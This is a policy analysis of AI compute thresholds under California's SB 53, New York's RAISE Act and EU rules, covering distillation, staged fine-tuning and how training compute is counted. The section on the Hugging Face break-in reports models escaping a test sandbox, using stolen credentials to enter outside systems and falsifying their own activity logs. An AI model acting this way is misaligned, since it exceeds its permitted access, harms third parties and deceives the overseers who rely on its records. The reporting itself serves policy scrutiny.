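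McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't explain how the computation was counted, except in a follow-up message. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that message confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. "Most" could mean six models in ten or nine in ten, and a share of models counts a small, cheap model the same as a large one. It's also unclear whether Anthropic counted the computation it used to produce training data.

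The strongest Claude models may well be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is compatible with higher totals for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable series, and guesses that several models in the mid-sized Opus series are below 10^26. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an early version of Mythos, quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that the model took around 10^27. If both guesses are right, SB 53 covers the top tier but misses several Opus models in the tier below.

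Nesov also had to revise his own estimate, which was that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations before reinforcement learning, on roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the announcement he considered a quarter of that total and half as many chips. To fit the new total to what he knew about prices, he had to change his assumptions about the number format used in training, how busy the chips were and how much text the models learned from. Anyone relying on the earlier estimate would have put these models at three times the legal threshold, when they may have been below it.

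### Why capable models fall below the line

Better algorithms are the best-supported explanation, although much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking efficient. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to them. Ordinary progress could account for his figures. If better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, as estimated earlier, then an ability that took 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 3 × 10^25 in December 2026.

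Some support comes from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 cut the compute a model needs by a factor of about three. On that guess, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations with the older methods now needs about 10^26, which is California's line.

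Data on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any reinforcement learning, are harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a larger example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So a developer can make a model much more capable without improving its ability to predict text. But these comparisons don't include compute totals, so they don't show whether the gains took little computation. A large amount of reinforcement learning could have greatly raised the total counted under the law.

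That also limits what the loss data can show about the next explanation, that developers have moved computation to uses the law doesn't count. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development, and Radar Digital reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to intensify reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both, so a developer that moves 3 × 10^25 operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning has the same total as before.

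The count leaves out the computation used to run a finished model, and it has no explicit rule for the training of a separate model whose outputs become training data. McCandlish's statement gives no figures for either. The closest thing to evidence is another of Nesov's guesses, that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If it did, some of its ability came from computation counted toward Mythos 5's total. Anthropic would have had a good engineering reason to do this even without SB 53, since a company can use a very large model it has already paid for to improve a cheaper one.

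Neither McCandlish's statement nor the discussion under backslashN's post offers any evidence that Anthropic deliberately stayed below the line. McCandlish's explanation can't rule it out, because a company that was avoiding the line would also credit its algorithms. Anthropic's actions before and since are more informative. Willison (2025) records that in early 2025, months before SB 53 passed, Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as below 10^26 and as costing a few tens of millions of dollars. This evidence is imperfect, because a federal reporting rule with the same threshold had been in force until January 2025, but the cost alone is a good enough reason for the model's size.

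Anthropic also expected later models to be much bigger, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. David Sacks, a technology investor, says this threshold would eventually cover far smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company keeping its models small to avoid the law would be unlikely to propose lowering the threshold.

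Anthropic would also have had little to gain from keeping another model under the line. If Mythos is above 10^26, Anthropic is already a large frontier developer, so it would avoid only a transparency report and some work on its framework. The incentive is much stronger for a company with plenty of revenue and no model above the line, because its first frontier model would make it subject to all the duties at once. Anthropic's figures provide no evidence about such a company, and McCandlish says he has no access to other developers' training data.

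Companies can also be under the line for reasons unrelated to California. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models were below 10^26. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek had trained them before SB 53 became law, but they are still a gap in the law's coverage. A better measure of capability wouldn't necessarily close that gap, because the weakness the testers found was in the models' safeguards.

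### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours. OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to be isolated, except for one internal service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently looking for material about their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation,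 reports that about 700 agents took part.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold", meaning the threshold for a reportable incident. The Act limits "critical safety incidents" to a few kinds: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; and certain cases in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that injured nobody doesn't obviously fit any of them.

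KQED and Mission Local also point to an exclusion for evaluations. In the statute, this exclusion is part of the deception category and covers evaluations designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was about hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so one could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the state evidently did not think the incident qualified.

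McCandlish gives a different reason, saying that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute line alone, according to IT之家. That would be true if the models involved were all below 10^26. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, but neither KQED nor Mission Local gives their training compute. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Since that bill also started at 10^26, his view makes sense only if at least one of the models was above that.

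The disagreement affects which rule California would need to change. If Snow's explanation is complete, lowering the compute line to 10^25 would not make a repeat of the break-in reportable. If the models were below the line, broadening the definition of an incident would not be enough, because the duty to report applies only to frontier models. Both could be true of the same incident, in which case the state would have to change both rules.

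### Requests for change and the annual review

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026, after the break-in, the company publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request doesn't show why the law didn't cover the incident, since a stronger law could have a lower compute threshold, a broader definition of an incident, or both.

California released its own proposals, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites as a reason dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The recommendations it lists would broaden incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The testing requirement would build on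 two recent state laws about auditors. The governor's explanation resembles Snow's more than McCandlish's, because the listed changes concern what companies must do and report, and none sets a new compute figure.

One of the proposals, statewide baseline standards for all AI companies, could nevertheless make the line less important. If those standards applied to every model a company makes, they would cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations even though it falls below the line. The governor's summary doesn't specify whether small developers would have the same testing duties as OpenAI. If they didn't, the state would again need a way to distinguish small developers from large ones.

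To keep its definitions up to date, SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds still suit their purpose. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* doubts that the department can persuade the legislature, and warns that an unchanged threshold will miss powerful new models while still catching older, less efficient ones.

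The review may also lack data. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to get right. To choose well, the department would need to know how capable the models just below 10^26 are and how much computation they took, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose either for those models. Unless companies volunteer their computation totals, the department will have to rely on outside estimates like the one Nesov had to revise.

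## Distillation and the question of counting the teacher model

Nesov guessed that Opus 4.8 learned from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic used distillation, with Mythos 5 as the teacher and Opus 4.8 as the student. Much of a student's ability can come from its teacher's enormous training run, even when the student's own compute total is small. The EU's rules explicitly exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total, and the American state laws don't mention it.

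### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pre-training, the developer compares these probabilities with the token that came next in some text, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. In distillation, the developer trains a teacher model, runs it on a large set of texts or questions, saves its outputs, and then trains a student model to reproduce them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) traces the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues.

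If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, training the student means making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) × log q_t(v)

Here t runs over the positions in the text and v over the tokens in the vocabulary. At position t, the teacher gives token v probability p_t(v) and the student gives it q_t(v), and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.89 there. The loss is lowest, about 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

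Often the developer has only the text the teacher generated. Then p_t(v) is 1 for the token the teacher generated and 0 for every other token, and the formula reduces to the one for ordinary training. Epoch AI reserves "distillation" for training on probabilities and uses "synthetic data" for training on the text. In most of the legal and political argument, "distillation" means both.

A student model needs less compute partly because each training token carries more information. Ordinary text shows one continuation, while the teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly as good. Even without the probabilities, a teacher can write out its reasoning for the exact problems the developer cares about, and web text seldom includes this. A small network can also often reproduce a solution that it would not have found on its own. The student therefore needs fewer parameters,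 fewer tokens or both, which reduces training compute because it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

### One student under three counting rules

In a hypothetical case, a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. It then uses the teacher to generate 1 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP at about 2 operations per parameter per token. Finally, it trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the trillion from the teacher, which takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

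| What the rule counts | Student's total | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's writing | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's training | About 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Under the Commission's rules, the total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the company keeps the teacher's text private. Counting the compute used to generate that text would make a difference under EU law only if the teacher wrote far more of it, about 8.2 of the 10 trillion tokens. Few developers seem to generate that large a share. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its heavy use of such data, took compute equal to about 25% of pre-training compute. In the example, the figure is already 56%.

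Matching the teacher's probabilities can take more compute than training on its text. Running the teacher over all 10 trillion tokens to get those probabilities would alone take 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts operations that directly help to update a model's parameters, so this computation probably belongs in the student's total and would put the student over the EU threshold. A company could stay under the threshold by using less of the teacher's output, perhaps with little loss of ability.

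Only counting the teacher's training changes a student's total a hundredfold. But the same 2 × 10^26 operations would be counted again for every student, so a company with ten students would appear to have used ten times as much computation as it did. This repetition is harmless if the total is used only to decide which models to examine, but it would make the total a misleading measure of what each student cost or can do.

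Adding a teacher model's full cost to its student's can also count the same training twice, as DeepSeek's models show. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting teachers by pointing out that DeepSeek put the direct cost of V3 at under $6 million but didn't report the cost of the stronger R1, from which V3 had learned. But DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's own base model, so the full totals for both would include much of the same training.

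### How close students come to their teachers

Counting the teacher's compute makes sense only if the student gains much of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT is small and predates modern chatbots, so its results may be a poor guide to today's systems.

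Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten. They base this mainly on students that are much smaller than their teachers, such as Orca, which used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. That would be a tenfold saving only if Orca were as capable as ChatGPT. In their one comparison at equal performance, with data from 2023, the best distilled models used 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a factor of 2.5. This comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

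DeepSeek published more telling results in January 2025. It further trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with its R1 model.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | Student, 32 billion parameters | Student, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 79.8% | 72.6% | 28.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 62.1% | 33.8% |
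| LiveCodeBench, programming | 65.9% | 57.2% | 16.9% |

The larger student came within ten points of R1 on each test. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without a teacher, the model reached only 47% on the mathematics test. Even if each distillation example was 10,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would have taken about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute Alibaba had used to train the base model.

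Alibaba's original training run for the 32-billion-parameter student's base model used about as much compute as the one behind R1, so the student isn't a low-compute substitute for R1. DeepSeek used little additional compute to give that base R1's skill at reasoning. The much smaller student lost most of that skill. All three tests also have answers that a computer or an answer key can check, so they give little idea of whether a student has kept its teacher's wider knowledge, or its ability to help somebody through a long laboratory procedure, which matters more for the dangers these laws address.

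Teachers and methods have improved since then, so the size of the gap may have changed, but people on opposite sides of the political dispute still agree that a gap remains. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memo from April acknowledges the same limit in Chinese copies of American models.

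### Teachers that stay inside the company

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the compute threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student model that falls below it. They call the hidden teacher "Incognito". In their view, whether this works depends on how carefully regulators verify compute and whether they look for models that a company uses only internally.

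Developers already use unreleased teacher models for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training when it released the students in April 2025. Applying the usual formula to Meta's figures gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth, 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick and 4.1 × 10^24 for Scout, which puts the teacher above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the students below it. Meta announced Behemoth publicly, which a company trying to hide a teacher would be unlikely to do. The commercial motive for distillation is sufficient, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, as Epoch AI points out.

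A teacher model kept off the EU market may carry no duties under the AI Act. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a 2024 article for the law firm Fenwick, notes that the Act covers only what a company places on the market or puts into service in the Union. A company could therefore train a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in Europe, and sell the student there. Harned doubts that the strategy is safe, because the Act also allows officials to classify a model by its capabilities. A student whose capabilities are close to its teacher's might well qualify.

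The American state laws apply more readily to the teacher model, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires a large developer's published framework to cover the risks of internal use and the security of unreleased models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks.

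A large company therefore can't escape the state laws by keeping its teacher model secret, but it does avoid publishing a transparency report on the teacher. Outsiders would see a general framework but no summary of what the teacher could do. The student, with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, isn't a frontier model in any of the three states, so the company could sell it to millions of people without a transparency report.

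### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover student models directly. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The definition also included any model that a developer produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, regardless of the student's own compute.

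The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2025 kept the clause but applied it only if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. The bill based this cost on the price of renting chips for the final training run. Heim and Koessler estimate hardware costs of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, which puts the student in the example at about $1.3 million. Renting is more expensive, but even at three times that price the student would cost less than $5 million. The clause as passed would therefore not have covered this student, although the clause as introduced would have.

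The definition of distillation left other gaps. It covered only "supervised" techniques that use a larger model to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that a student model scoring ten points below its teacher on a science test was not equivalent. The definition also excluded a student as large as its teacher, and perhaps one trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher scoring its outputs. Finally, the teacher had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model distilled from a student below that threshold was exempt.

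The duties also depended on who did the distilling, because they applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A company that trained its own large teacher would normally have passed that threshold, but a rival that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have made a "frontier model" without taking on any duties under the Act.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill would put broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text modelled on California's. The new text omits the distillation clause. Under its own terms, the 2025 text would have taken effect about a week before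 she signed the amendment, so the clause was in force for a few days at most. Some summaries, such as one in the National Law Review, describe the clause as part of the Act.

Hochul's complaint was general, and the clause may have disappeared simply because California had nothing like it. The amendment also narrowed the definition of "deploy". Under the 2025 text, using a model counted as deploying it, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating, and a developer had to have safeguards in place first. A company that used a secret teacher model to write training data for a different model might therefore have been deploying the teacher. Under the current text, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, so this use no longer counts.

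### Copying without the owner's consent

In all these cases the same company owns both models, or the law treats them as if it did. The most prominent disputes in 2026, however, were about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission. Those disputes are mainly about property and trade, and a compute threshold is poorly suited to settling them.

Defense One (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw 16 million exchanges from Claude. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by disguised methods. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the first official responses, in April: the White House memo and a bill in a House committee that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions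 against them.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming the three companies that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the advisory put the amount extracted since late 2024 at billions of tokens. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the advisory also alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

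China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded. The Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charge (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The US had made similar accusations in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled the model, and that some credited the company's technical innovations.

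These replies answer different charges. Distillation is common and legal, as AsiaOne confirms, but that doesn't address whether the companies used false accounts or broke the terms of service of the firms they bought access from. AsiaOne also found disagreement about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. A US official said Washington regards it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

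The alleged volume could matter a great deal. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 would also come to billions of tokens if they averaged several thousand each, and they were enough to change a model's reasoning dramatically. But the alleged volume is thousands of times less text than a model needs for pre-training, so a company that extracted it would still have had to build a strong base model by other means.

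The same volume is tiny compared with a compute threshold. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would have used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to write them, or 0.3% of the EU threshold. Adding the compute used to train the teacher would decide whether the threshold was crossed, but the copying company doesn't know that figure and the teacher's owner usually keeps it secret. There is also no sign that the Chinese companies distilled American models to stay under a safety threshold. Wanting to get the ability cheaply while American export controls limit their access to chips is enough to explain why they did it.

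Copying a model through distillation creates a separate safety problem. According to the Washington Examiner, the White House memo says it lets copiers remove the original model's protections. A student model learns from the answers it sees, so if a company collects only useful answers on programming or chemistry, the student sees few examples of the teacher refusing. Regulators can't detect this by counting operations, even if they include the teacher's.

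### Would counting teachers cover too many harmless models?

The simplest way to close the gap, and one of two that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. The obvious objection is that this would include many models that nobody needs to worry about. Suppose a shop buys 100 million tokens of sample conversations from a leading AI company and uses them to train a 1-billion-parameter general-purpose chatbot. The training takes only 6 × 10^17 FLOP, but adding the teacher's 2 × 10^26 legally makes the chatbot a frontier model.

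Pistillo and Villalobos answer that enforcement would be manageable, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10^24. Those numbers cover only developers of large models, so they don't limit how many people could train small students from one large teacher. A team of six made Orca, one such student, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede in a footnote that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow.

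Their other proposal, to divide the threshold by the compute that distillation saves, fits the numbers better. With a tenfold saving, the thresholds for distilled models would be 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The shop's chatbot is far below both. The student in the example, at 1.8 × 10^24, would be covered in the EU but still not in the United States. If the real saving is closer to 2.5-fold, the lowered thresholds would be too strict for most students. A single factor also can't be right for both of DeepSeek's students.

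Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model but exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others, since everyone has access to those. A company's own recent open releases, perhaps from the previous six months, would still count, so that it couldn't publish a half-finished model and then treat it as exempt. This rule exempts hobbyists who distill open models but doesn't clearly exempt the shop, which paid for its data.

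The objection is convincing against a rule with no limits. It is much weaker against a rule that counts the teacher only if the same company or an affiliate trained it and the student is a general-purpose model whose own compute exceeds a modest minimum. With that minimum set at 10^24 FLOP, the rule would cover the student in the example and exempt the shop's chatbot on two grounds. The company would already know both compute totals, so it wouldn't need figures from a competitor. However, companies could deliberately keep students below the minimum, and a small student tuned for dangerous biology could still fall below it.

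The extra work for the company could be modest. A student is usually weaker than its teacher, so tests of the teacher's capabilities often give a reasonable upper limit for the student's, unless the company has trained the student further in a particular field. The student's safeguards always need fresh tests, because a student can learn its teacher's skills without learning to refuse the requests its teacher refuses.

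## Training in stages and computation spent after training

A company can build on an existing model by training its parameters further, rather than distilling it into a new model. If one company does all the training, the EU and California both add up the computation from the different stages. If a second company does the later training, the law has to specify whether the result is a new model, who is responsible for it, and whether the first company's computation counts towards its total.

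*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A regulator could test both versions and compare their behaviour, or could predict the change from something easier to measure, such as the compute or data used in the modification. The study leaves the cut-off to policymakers, who have so far mostly based it on compute.

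### Three rules for a model with two developers

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate clause for fine-tuned models. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A model fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations was a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it posed no unreasonable risk.

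The definition of a derivative also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was presumably a drafting mistake, since removing a model's safeguards can take very little fine-tuning.

The clause also applied only if the bill already covered the starting model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning any other model would not have counted. A second company could have added 9 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, and the bill would probably not have covered the resulting model.

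SB 53, which California enacted, adds the computation used in later modifications to that of the original training run. Its definition doesn't require the same company to have done both, so the total should determine whether the modified model is a frontier model. It is less clear whether a second company that modifies the model becomes a frontier developer. If it performed only a small part of the computation, it could argue that it has not itself trained a model of that size.

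Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the original counts as a model with systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

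The final guidelines are looser than the draft the European Commission published in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The table applies the draft and the three rules to two cases. Company A trains the original model, and company B, acting independently, modifies it. The amounts are multiples of each law's compute threshold, which is 10^26 in California and 10^25 in the EU.

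| Rule | A uses 0.8 of the line, B adds 0.25 | A uses 2 times the line, B adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Apparently not covered, because A's model wasn't | New covered model, with B as its developer |
| SB 53 | Frontier model, at 1.05 × 10^26 | Frontier model, at 2.4 × 10^26 |
| EU draft, April 2025 | B has systemic-risk duties if it knows, or should know, A's total | B has systemic-risk duties |
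| EU guidelines, July 2025 | B normally has no provider duties (31%) | B normally has no provider duties (20%) |

### A sum above the line and an addition below one third

In the EU version of the first case, A trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. B then adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 31% of A's total and just short of one third (2.67 × 10^24). The finished model has taken 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

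The April draft had a rule for this situation. If the original model's training compute was below 10^25 FLOP and the sum was above it, the modifier would have had to assess the systemic risks of the whole modified model. The draft's reason was that nobody else would have done so. The July guidelines have no such rule for modifiers, and the Commission doesn't seem to have explained the change.

The Commission could still treat B as a provider, because one third is only an indication and officials could find that a 31% addition had changed the model significantly. B's total would then include A's computation, since the guidelines count the training behind any parameters that a developer reuses. The same would presumably apply if B had added 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only 8% more computation than in the example, but B would go from normally having no duties as a provider to having all of them.

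When a modification uses less than one third of the original model's training compute, it isn't clear who is responsible for the modified model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the original provider's own model may be below the regulatory compute threshold, and the Act doesn't oblige the modifier to tell that provider what it changed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that unclear definitions make it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

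This gap is narrow for a single modification. A modification that adds at most one third to the original compute can take a model over 10^25 only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24, and the total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. An honest compute estimate can also be wrong by nearly one third.

Successive modifications widen the gap. Suppose B adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP three times. Each addition is 25% of A's original total, but together they come to 75% and bring the model to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines don't say whether to add them up. Orrick thinks it is prudent for companies to keep a running total because the Act emphasizes cumulative compute. If the Commission counts the additions together, B becomes a provider with its second one.

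A running total for each company wouldn't help if different companies made the modifications. If three firms in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the model ends up at about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and none of the firms has passed one third. The draft's rule on the sum would have applied from the first addition, provided each firm could reasonably be expected to know the model's cumulative total.

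Under that rule, however, if A's model had used 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, a small firm that added 6 × 10^22, or 0.6%, would have had to assess the systemic risks of a model that was almost entirely A's work. A rule that required both a total above the threshold and a minimum addition, perhaps 10% or 15%, would exempt that firm and still cover B.

The second case in the table matters more for safety because it involves models already over the EU threshold. The draft guidelines set a fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying them. As Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes, the final guidelines made the limit relative to the compute used to train the original model. If the original model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 6.7 × 10^25, which is 20 times the draft's limit and more than six times the EU threshold. The Commission reasons that training on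 a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would be harsher on modifiers of large models. The relative limit is fair to modifiers, but it lets a second company do a large amount of training without its own risk assessment.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the old fixed limit still applies. Modifiers of the largest models therefore benefit from a high estimate of that compute, which reverses the usual incentive to estimate low.

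All of this applies only to companies that act independently. If A pays B to do the extra training, the work belongs to A's model and A must count it. If B fine-tunes through an online service while A keeps control of the parameters, the European Commission decides case by case whose modification it is, and control may be an important factor. Dividing a training run among companies or data centres does not reduce the total computation, though it can make the total harder for outsiders to see. The law can address this by adding the parts together and making someone responsible for the total. SB 1047 defined a "person" to include a group acting in concert, and the EU guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider.

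The April draft would also have treated some of a provider's own further training as creating a distinct model, but the final guidelines don't. The change affects deadlines as well as counting. Bird & Bird point out that the August 2027 deadline for models on the EU market before August 2025 also covers their later versions. A provider could add a great deal of reinforcement learning to such a model in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

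### Building on earlier models

A developer can also save computation by using an old model to help train a new one, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model reuse. Distillation is one kind. In another, called kickstarting, the old model demonstrates a task to the new one, which may eventually surpass it. A third, reincarnation, uses an already trained agent to speed up a new reinforcement learning run.

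In model expansion, a developer takes a small trained network, enlarges it, for instance by adding layers, and continues training. The larger network starts with much of what the small one learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. A model that would need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch would then need between 3.6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. The EU threshold falls within that range.

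The EU counts the compute used to train inherited parameters, so a developer that expands a small network into a larger one must include the compute used to train the small one. If the earlier model only supplied demonstrations for the new model to learn from, its training compute probably doesn't count, by analogy with a teacher model in distillation. Any saving that remains after a full count is an ordinary efficiency gain, which only a lower threshold can offset.

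### Small amounts of training with large effects

Rules such as the one-third test assume that a small amount of extra computation makes a small difference. Pistillo and Villalobos tried to calculate how much extra training makes a detectable one. They use a scaling law in which a model's prediction error L falls as its training compute C rises:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

In the data behind this law, the error varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for an improvement of 2%. That requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, an increase of 14.4%. They round this up and propose that the United States count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether it is done all at once or in stages. This would exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1%, but include Company B's 31%.

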